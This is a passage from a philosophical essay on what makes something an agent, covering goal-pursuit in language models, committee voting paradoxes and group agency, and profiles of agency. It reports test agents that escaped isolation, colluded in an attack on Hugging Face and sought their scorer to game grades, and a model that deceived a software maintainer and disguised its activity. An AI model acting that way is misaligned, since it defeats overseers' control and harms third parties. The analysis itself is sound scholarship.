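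A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Testing whether the map guides the moves requires changing the map and seeing whether the moves change. Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the squares of the grid or just before the move. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had worked, had no effect. Changing every layer at the squares comes close to showing the model a different grid, so it remains unclear whether the map guides the moves.

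Even a map that did guide the model's moves would correspond to a belief, not a desire. A model that had to avoid the goal square would need to represent the square's location just as much as one that had to reach it. A realist about goals would also want to find a state that determines whether the model approaches the square or avoids it.

### Choosing a goal

In these experiments, people set the task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that picked their own goals with 175 people who had played the same game. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to brew, guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients, and learned whether the guess had worked. The game ended with a surprise test on all the recipes.

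People typically explored, worked out one recipe after another, and then practised them in turn. They guessed correctly in 40% of rounds during the game and 64% of the time in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped markedly in the test because they had tended to find one recipe that worked and keep brewing it. They and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose the easier potions more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated itself and chose hard potions about as often as people did, and it scored almost perfectly on the recipes it had practised, but it spread its choices less evenly. Asking models to reason step by step, or to behave like the students in the original study, made little difference to the overall result.

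Brewing the same potion repeatedly makes sense for someone who wants to succeed as often as possible, and nobody had told the players to learn every recipe. So the models may have had a different goal from most people. Or they may just have been repeating themselves, since Everitt and colleagues found that some weaker models got stuck producing the same output. Gemini, Claude and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, also favoured the first potion on the list. Because the potions' positions varied between versions of the game, this was a preference for the position rather than for a particular potion.

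Runs of the same model also differed from one another far less than people did. Ou (2026), a software engineer, found something similar in an informal experiment that repeatedly gave coding agents an empty computer and no goal. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, every time, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list. These systems still choose something to do when they have no task, and training presumably determines what they choose.

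### Whether a goal must come from within

Ruth's system looks for a flat because she told it to. Some authors hold that genuine agency requires more than this. Among other things, *Against Coercion* (2026) requires a drive for self-preservation and self-generated activity. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) distinguish "agentic" systems, whose competence depends on workflows engineers have built around a model, from "agentive" systems, whose goals, identity and decision-making are internal. In a passage Downes (2026) quotes, they add that a fuller kind of agent keeps learning by updating its own network from experience.

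Whether a goal is inside a system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The text containing Ruth's request is outside the language model but inside the system that combines the model and its scaffold. People also keep goals outside their heads. A woman with severe memory loss might write her plans in a notebook and consult it every morning. Somebody could change what she does that day by forging an entry, just as somebody could edit an OpenClaw file. This makes her easy to manipulate, but she still acts when she carries out the plans written there.

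The philosopher Tom Cochrane has a different objection. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), he argues that a program is an agent only if its goals don't depend on a human. He accepts that AI systems develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but thinks these are meaningless apart from the aims people give the systems. He compares the sub-goals to a footballer's run past a defender. The run makes sense only because she wants to score, and scoring makes sense only because she wants to play football.

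He is right that sub-goals depend on larger goals, but this doesn't mean an agent must have set the larger goal herself. A schoolgirl whose teacher makes her play football may not care about the game, but she still runs past the defender on purpose. An accountant who files a tax return because her manager asked her to is plainly acting, and so is a soldier who holds a bridge because a general wants it held. According to *Validity Is What You Need*, an agent in one common sense of the word is someone who acts for another's purpose, as an estate agent does.

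Cochrane could reply that these people have made the goals their own. The accountant wants her salary, the soldier may be loyal or afraid of punishment, and the girl would rather play than get into trouble. Each could refuse, and each has some further goal that nobody assigned, which makes them different from Ruth's system. But those further goals also came from outside. Natural selection gave people hunger and fear, and their upbringing taught them what to be loyal to. If a goal from outside could never belong to an agent, people would have no goals of their own. *Autoreflection* cites a tradition in developmental psychology, going back to Lev Vygotsky, on which even a child's sense of being an "I" begins with other people naming and addressing her.

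A better version of the objection is that the system's goals do nothing for it, wherever they came from. Cochrane holds that a genuine agent pursues goals for the sake of things it cares about, and that living things can do this because their minds grow out of the processes that keep them alive. Hunger came from natural selection, but eating benefits the person who is hungry, whereas finding a flat does nothing for Ruth's system. Shea draws a similar line but still describes AI systems as acting for imposed purposes. That seems right, since a soldier who dies holding a bridge and a bee that stings both act without benefiting from it.

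The person who gave a system its goal need not do anything once the task has begun. Suppose Ruth asks a system to find her a flat, then moves in with a friend and forgets that she asked. The system goes on searching, and when one landlord does not answer emails, it tries another. A thermostat also goes on working after its owner has left, but it could not change its approach in this way. That is a better reason for denying that it acts than the fact that somebody else set its dial.

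*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a practical reason to care whether a system's objective comes from within, which is that such an objective could survive changes to the system's instructions and persist unnoticed through testing. The goal Ruth gave the system probably would not. If she remembers the search and tells the system she no longer needs a flat, it will stop and do nothing until somebody gives it another task. An accountant whose manager cancels a project still has other things she wants to do, such as going home and cooking dinner. The system may have no goals left after the search, but it was still the one looking for a flat while the search lasted.

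## A committee, a swarm and the question of which system is the agent

An accountant files a tax return because her manager asked her to. People also say that the firm she works for hopes to pay less tax or plans to open an office in Leeds. If these statements are literally true, the firm is an agent as well as the people in it. Philip Pettit and Christian List, whose conditions for free will appeared earlier in the example of Anna's café order, argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from a problem with voting.

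Suppose three members of a parish committee have to decide whether to cut down an old oak near a playground. They agree to cut it down if and only if it is diseased and would hit the playground if it fell. They vote as follows:

| | Is it diseased? | Would it hit the playground? | Cut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

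Each member is consistent, but the committee accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because a different pair of members supports each premise, and only Cleo supports both. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

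If the committee follows the vote on the conclusion, it keeps the tree, and its minutes contain three judgements that cannot all be true. If it votes only on the premises and accepts the conclusion that follows from them, it cuts the tree down although two of its three members oppose this. It could also keep the tree and overturn one of its votes on the premises.

A group's views can differ even more from those of its members. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They will give it up if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the rise, even though two of the three accept each condition.

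A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for issues connected like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of consistent views that the members might hold
- give every member equal weight
- decide each issue in the same way, using only the members' views on that issue
- always produce complete and consistent judgements.

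Voting only on the premises breaks the third requirement, because it ignores what the members think about cutting down the tree.

### From consistent judgements to a group agent

A group that never votes on premises and conclusions at the same meeting will still run into the problem, because its decisions accumulate. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Even if every member has a consistent budget in mind, a majority may vote yes, which commits the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes. Pettit argues that a group cannot pursue a purpose effectively, or persuade anyone that it is doing so, if it leaves such inconsistencies in place. It has to let its earlier judgements limit its later ones, or sometimes revise the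 earlier ones, even when most members would vote otherwise.

A group that does this forms judgements and intentions, keeps them over time, adjusts them when they conflict, and acts on them. Pettit thinks this is enough to make it an agent distinct from its members. When the workers' chairperson announces that they will give up the pay rise, the group intends something that none of them yet intends. The decision then causes the members to form intentions to carry it out. He does not claim that the group is mysterious. Another group whose members had all the same attitudes, including the same willingness to follow the procedure, would make the same group judgements.

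Anthony Quinton held that talk of what groups want is only a metaphor. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that most workers are. This reading works well for opinion polls but not for the three workers, none of whom wants to give up the rise. Quinton's defenders could say that a statement about what the group wants is shorthand for saying that its members accept a procedure and the procedure gave this result. Pettit accepts that those facts settle what the group intends. But facts about Anna's neurons also settle what she orders, and we still say that she prefers tea.

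*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the dilemma is about how to design institutions, not whether group minds exist. The dilemma alone doesn't show that a committee is an agent, since it may only show that majority voting is a bad way to run one. Pettit also needs the claim that a group with a better procedure behaves like an agent, and how far real groups do is a question for research.

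Members can also manipulate the procedure. If the committee votes only on the premises, Ava can save the tree by voting that it is healthy. Someone who treats the committee as a single agent will say that it doubts the tree is diseased, and will miss that Ava voted that way to save the tree. But the committee's judgement still has effects of its own. If somebody asks next month for money to treat the disease, the minutes will show that the committee found no disease, and Ava may have to vote against the request.

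The committee can still be an agent even if its goals came from the parish council that set it up. Pettit considers a related objection, that a system is not really an agent if it works by remote control or if somebody rigged its responses in advance. He replies that a group of this kind forms its judgements and intentions internally. If the council told the members how to vote, the council would be the only agent, but it has only told them what to decide about. The committee's purpose still originated with the council, but the accountant is acting when she prepares a tax return, even though that purpose didn't originate with her.

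Groups do depend on their members in a way that the accountant does not depend on her neurons. Pettit holds that a member whose own aims conflict with the group's can choose whether to act for it. Ava can resign, and if Ben and Cleo also resign, the committee no longer exists.

### Pooling without a purpose

List applies these ideas to AI in an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*. He says an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment to pursue them. A crowd flowing through a public space may form patterns that nobody planned, but it isn't an agent. Corporations and churches can be agents, and List calls them the first artificial ones. He thinks they offer a template for dealing with AI systems, for example when nobody can trace a harm to a particular person. In such cases the law can hold a corporation liable and take its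 assets, though it is less clear what it could take from an AI system.

Groups can outperform their members without being agents. List describes a study in which Nicholas Miller invented an imaginary student who answered every question in a multiple-choice exam with the class's most common answer. This student did much better on average than the real ones, but pooling their answers did not give it a goal.

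Groups of AI programs can also favour something their members do not. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, describes experiments in which language-model agents met in random pairs and earned a reward if they picked the same word. Each agent saw only its own recent encounters. Some populations reliably settled on one word although their members had no preference on their own, and some settled on the word their members disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable, but the group size needed to make the result practically certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand.

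Quinton's account does not fit these populations, since what the group favours is not what most members favour. But these populations are still more like List's crowd than a committee. The common word results from members' many attempts to match a partner, and there is no sign that the population keeps track of the word or defends it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which the company had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many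 had been given impossible tasks, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score.

Some of this activity was highly organised. While one agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for putting actions on hold and vetoing them. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent in charge of it did not respond. A teammate hesitated to replace the file because only one agent was supposed to do so. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The team's past practice guided its new decision, much as Pettit requires.

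The rules did not always work. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's work.

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI programs classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. 97 agents sought information about the program that scored them, or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help their peers or the group. For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was understanding the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or records. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, and they warn that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

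These figures fit Quinton's account well. If nearly every agent wanted to know about the scorer, "the swarm wanted to know about the scorer" may be only a short way of saying so. The swarm's most important mistake fits the account too. Within hours the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. This belief explains days of the group's behaviour, but the individual agents held it too.

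Evidence of a group goal would have to be something that the members' own goals do not explain. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could only help the others, at the risk of failing their own tasks. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." This is good evidence that the agent cared about more than its own task, although some volunteers had already decided that they were likely to fail. But helping others can be a member's own goal. Someone who gives money to strangers is pursuing a goal of her own, and she does not form an agent with them.

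A goal that outlasts the members who started it would be better evidence. The agent that set up the main channel passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then organised much of the work. But early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack soon died down. Most firms that lost their directors would appoint new ones, though the comparison is not quite fair, because the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, and the remaining agents lost their access the next day.

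Applying the causal test to the group could also help. Suppose an experimenter had convinced the coordinators, but not the other agents, that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer. If the coordinators had then called off the attack, and even agents that still hoped to find solutions there had obeyed, the group's plan would have overridden its members' own plans. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the channel did join the attack once it looked promising, but nearly all of them had their own reasons to, so their joining is less informative.

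Consistency is weaker evidence of a group agent here than in a committee, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, and copies of one model will often judge alike. If Ava, Ben and Cleo always agreed, their committee would need no procedure to stay consistent. The team that followed precedent is therefore a better candidate for a group agent than the swarm, which looks more like hundreds of agents with the same goal.

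### Where to draw the boundary

In *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, Variengien (2026) thinks that calling the network, the running instance or the persona "the AI" does not tell us who is making a deal with it or who holds power when many instances act together. He proposes thinking of coordinated groups as organisations. *Hierarchical Agency* observes that agents often consist of other agents, as a corporation consists of departments. So more than one of the individual, its team and the swarm could be an agent at the same time.

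Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices the observer makes, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a choice:

- **An agent has a boundary.** When a person uses a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
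- **It is the source of its actions.** In the causal test, the answer depends on which variables the observer includes.
- **It has a goal.** One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C wants 20°C, or that a rock wants to convince everybody that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero is compatible with any behaviour whatever. The observer therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
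- **It adapts.** A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them well. If they are right, the swarm may seem to be an agent for anyone who chooses to see it as one.

This does not follow from the choice of boundary. If a blind man finds his way along the street with a stick, we can say that he is using a tool or that the man and stick together are feeling their way. These descriptions do not conflict, and in both someone is walking along the street. Likewise, whether one agent was pursuing a goal is a different question from whether its team was, and each can have a true answer.

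An observer also can't make a group an agent just by drawing a boundary around it. Pettit mentions people with even telephone numbers as an example of an arbitrary group. If we drew a boundary around every second agent in the swarm, we would have no reason to expect those agents to work more closely with one another than with the rest. The team with the missing file is different because its members responded to one another's plans and objections. An experimenter could check this by cutting off their communication. Each agent could still try to pass its own test, but the team could no longer decide who should replace the file.

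The choices about goals and adaptation differ from the choice of a boundary. Two observers who count different changes as adaptation will disagree about whether a thermostat adapts, but they will make the same predictions about it, even when its heater cools the room. They therefore differ only about what to call its behaviour.

Some ways of using a word are also better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains behaviour. That criterion would exclude both the rock's goal and the beliefs of Dennett's lectern, because neither helps predict or explain what the object does.

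Observers with sensible frames may still disagree about whether the swarm is a group agent. One may require a group agent to have a settled way of making decisions, while another may require only that its members divide up the work and pass it on. If they agree about every message the agents sent and what the agents would have done in other circumstances, there may be nothing left for them to discover. They would still be right to agree that the team with the missing file was more like a committee than the other 1,200 agents were.

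## The cases compared, and whether agency is one property or several

If a team within a swarm can be more like an agent than the swarm is, agency comes in degrees. Several accounts go further and describe a system by a profile, which records how far it has each of several features. Dung uses five:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks certain states in many situations and returns to them after disturbances. At a higher level, it works out what its actions would lead to and how good that would be.
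- Autonomy: it can start acting without anybody setting it off. At a higher level, it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without anybody else's mediation.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another in pursuit of a distant goal, and has learned to value some things as means to others.
- Intentionality: it has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them.

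On this account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A cat therefore has more agency than a bacterium. But neither a bacterium nor a program that has learned chess ranks above the other, because the program plans better and the bacterium has more effect on the physical world. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes its own set of measures, also warns against combining them into a single score.

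MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions for the Causal Incentives Working Group:

- Degrees of freedom: how many options the system has.
- Influence: how much difference its behaviour makes.
- Speed of adaptation: how soon it adjusts when the consequences of its behaviour change.
- Effectiveness of adaptation: how well it performs after such a change, compared with before.
- Robustness: how many kinds of change in its surroundings it can adapt to.
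- Retargetability: how many different goals it can take on.
- Coherence: how similar the goals behind its various decisions are.
- Self-preservation: how far it acts to keep itself going.

The criteria for agency rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but AlphaGo is more coherent than a human and has far fewer options.

The dimensions an account uses depend partly on its purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want to help people govern AI systems, so besides autonomy and efficacy they include how complex a system's goals are and how general its abilities are.

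Authors also use "autonomy" in different senses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a system works without involving its user. By this definition, a system that edits files but asks permission each time may have more agency and less autonomy than one that works alone and can change very little. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls a system autonomous if nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. Ruth's flat-hunting system would become autonomous in this sense if nobody could stop it any longer, even though it would still have the goal she gave it.

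### The ten cases side by side

The table leaves out autonomy and shows whether a system has purposes of its own, which in Shea's sense are purposes that nobody imposed from outside. It uses "options" in the same weak sense as for Mr Jones and his sprinkler.

| Case | Options | Influence | Adaptation | Coherence | Purposes of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heater on or off | One room | None by itself | High, with one set point | No |
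| Simulated mouse | Left or right | Whether it gets the cheese | Yes | High | No |
| Bacterium | Run or tumble | Where it swims | Little in one cell, more over generations | Fairly high | Yes, but disputed |
| Wasp and rat | Several | Prey, food | Rat yes, wasp disputed | Partial, because of habits | Yes |
| Climber | Many, but not over the slip | High | Yes, but not in the slip | As in most people | Yes |
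| Jones, watched by Black | Disputed | His vote | Masked by Black | As in most people | Yes |
| Paralysed woman | What to think about | Her own mind | Yes, in her thinking | As in most people | Yes |
| Chatbot | Many replies | Its readers | In training and within a conversation | Disputed | Probably not |
| Language model with tools | Many | Wide | Yes, within a task | Good over about a day's work | Probably not |
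| Committee or swarm | Many | An oak tree, Hugging Face | Committee yes, swarm unclear | Depends on its procedures | Disputed |

The climber scores well in every column, yet dropping the other man was not one of his actions. A profile describes a system, so we can't use it to tell which of the system's movements are actions. We still need an account like Davidson's or Frankfurt's for that.

Some entries depend on how we describe the case, for example on which of Jones's choices we ask about, or on whether we treat the chatbot as one conversation or as the whole network.

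The adaptation column mixes different kinds of adaptation. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between four kinds of agent. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. The bacterium is mostly Darwinian. A rat that presses out of habit is Skinnerian, and one whose pressing is goal-directed is closer to Popperian. MacDermott and colleagues think language models are probably Gregorian, since they learn from human writing and from instructions in the prompt. The thermostat adapts only if we count its designers as part of the system.

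Researchers disagree more about purposes. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* would reject the table's entry for the bacterium, because it treats natural selection as an outside designer. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied the conditions of individuality, normativity and asymmetry to language models in 2025 and concluded that current models are not agents at all. The table's entry for language models is a weaker "probably not", because a system can act for a purpose that somebody gave it.

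People who agree about which individuals are agents can still disagree about groups. Fourie describes Manuel Velasquez's objection that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because only individual people have conscious minds. This counts against group agency only if agency requires consciousness. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups can qualify as autonomous agents on Barandiaran and colleagues' approach but not on one based on intention. Pettit would disagree with the second claim, since he thinks a committee with the right procedures does form intentions. *A Matter of Time* requires evidence that the group keeps itself going by a standard of its own, and that it controls itself in ways that its members' agency does not fully explain. A committee that dissolves when three people resign would struggle to meet this requirement, and so would the swarm,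 whose attack faded once its coordinators stopped.

### Language models since 2024

The entries for language models would have looked different a few years ago. In 2024 Dung scored them low on efficacy because a plain model only produces text, which a person must act on. He also thought ChatGPT lacked even minimal autonomy because it waited for a prompt. MacDermott and colleagues asked why governments can pursue building projects for decades while early language agents such as AutoGPT quickly "veer off course".

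Neither remark fits the tool-using systems of 2026. Fourie describes a security test that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Its plan needed the maintainer's approval, but influence can pass through somebody else, as when a locked-in patient signals to a nurse. The model also kept to one aim through several quite different steps.

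AI agents now stay on course much longer than AutoGPT did, but *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they remain vulnerable to drifting goals, distractions and accumulated errors over long interactions.

### Whether the dimensions belong together

A profile does not explain why its dimensions belong on one list. One explanation is that agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is organised and not just what interests us. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which is about intelligence, describes a kind of category that would suit agency, the homeostatic property cluster. This is a set of properties that causal mechanisms tend to keep together, and it allows borderline cases. Members of a species, for example, share anatomy, genes and behaviour because they interbreed and have common ancestors, and hybrids are borderline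 cases.

Chai and Railton defend a view of this sort. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They call the set a "functional kind" because the capacities work together. A system that represents its options and has a goal can form expectations about what each option is worth. When an expectation turns out wrong, the system can learn from the error and decide better next time. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input. *Agency as a functional kind* proposes the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the single property behind all the others.

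On the other side, Elijah Millgram argues that "agent" is like "game", Wittgenstein's example of a word that covers many things that share no single feature. Walden (2018) explains in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* that Millgram compares theories of action to styles of programming. Programmers invented those styles to solve problems, and it would be silly to argue about which is essential to being a program. Millgram thinks philosophers should likewise ask which ways of controlling behaviour are worth building. Walden replies that past definitions may have failed only because nobody has found the right one. He concludes that agency does have a nature, but an essentially contested one, like that of art. This seems more plausible for human agency, which people can reshape by arguing about how to live, than for the agency of a bacterium.

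Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal setting, rather than being a measurable property of an individual. They also warn that calling AI models agents may help companies shift blame onto the models, which is a good reason to be careful with the label. But the label does not affect whether the simulated mouse goes left after the cheese has moved.

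*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the means to carry out a plan, and shows that separate systems can supply them. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the patient's wishes supply the goal and the doctor supplies the rest. Google Maps plans routes but has no goals of its own. The essay still holds that an effective agent needs all four in some form. So finding them in separate systems is not evidence that agency has no core.

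If agency is a natural kind, systems that score high on one dimension and low on another should be rare, or should depend on something else to supply what they lack. Strengthening one feature should also tend to strengthen others. If the abilities are only loosely linked, engineers should be able to combine them almost as they like, and a high score on one will be a poor guide to the rest. Dung argues that his dimensions, apart from goal-directedness, are conceptually independent. This doesn't show that they can be combined freely in practice, because feathers and gills are conceptually independent too, and no animal has both.

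Machines often have some features of agency without others. A satellite navigation system guides drivers to a destination but does nothing to preserve itself. Someone who thinks agency is a natural kind can reply that the system needs a driver to supply the goal and turn the wheel. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a better explanation, which is that evolution probably selected for all the features of agency at once, whereas artificial systems need not face much of that pressure. Agency could then be a natural kind among animals but not among machines. We can reasonably assume that a dog that finds its way home also wants to stay alive, without assuming the same of a route planner.

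Developers also push these features to develop together, though. They want systems that can finish a day's work, which requires influence, planning and coherence, and all three have increased as language models have gained tools. Self-preservation would be a better test of whether the features support one another, because developers rarely ask for it. If the features do support one another, systems that pursue long tasks should tend to acquire self-preservation, since a system cannot finish its task if it is switched off. If the features are only loosely linked, developers should be able to leave it out. Planning is another test. According to the essay on decomposing agency, a powerful general planner with no goals of its own is possible in principle, but in practice it may acquire them.

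### Proposals for a minimum

Dung combines his profile with a threshold. A system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent, however it scores on the rest of the profile, so he counts all bacteria as agents but no pocket calculators. Chai and Railton are less strict and allow that a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic form of agency, though not much of it.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, base their minimum on how a system turns an input I into an output R. Leaving out random noise, they distinguish three classes:

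- Class I: R = αI. The system passes on its input, perhaps scaled up or down, and has no memory.
- Class II: R = T[I]. The system transforms its input and may use a memory of past inputs, but the transformation T is fixed.
- Class III: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ], and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). Each output alters the transformation that the next input will meet, according to a rule G.

They propose that every agent must be in Class III, but not that every Class III system is an agent. One of their Class III examples is an electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity to its own recent activity, which hardly anyone would call an agent. They put a simple thermostat in Class I. McCarthy's thermostat seems to belong in Class II, because at 20°C its heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 19°C or 21°C. Neither class meets their requirement for agency. *E. coli* probably does, since the cell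 keeps resetting its sensitivity to food, even though it does little better than a thermostat on the causal test.

The boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what one counts as memory. If the changing transformation Tₜ is counted as part of a Class III system's memory, the system falls in Class II, because G, the rule that updates Tₜ, never changes. Language models are hard to classify for this reason. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, which suggests Class II, but what it writes early in a task changes how it responds to everything that follows, which suggests Class III. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference, because it would make agency a matter of perspective, but their own minimum for agency also seems to require a choice about what to count as memory.

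Other accounts require much more of an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) is about agents that model the world, compare the consequences of their options and select the best, which excludes the bacterium and the rat acting out of habit. *Active Inference* cites two definitions by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. The weak one requires independence, communication, responsiveness and initiative, and the strong one adds states such as belief, intention and emotion. AI researchers mostly kept the weak definition.

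Someone who sets a high minimum for agency can agree with Dung about everything a bacterium does. The two may just use the word "agent" for different purposes, such as explaining deliberation or comparing a cell with a calculator. A minimum is more than a choice of words if meeting it changes what else a system can do. The ability to predict outcomes is a good candidate for such a minimum, because it lets a rat stop pressing for a poisoned pellet without first getting and tasting another one.
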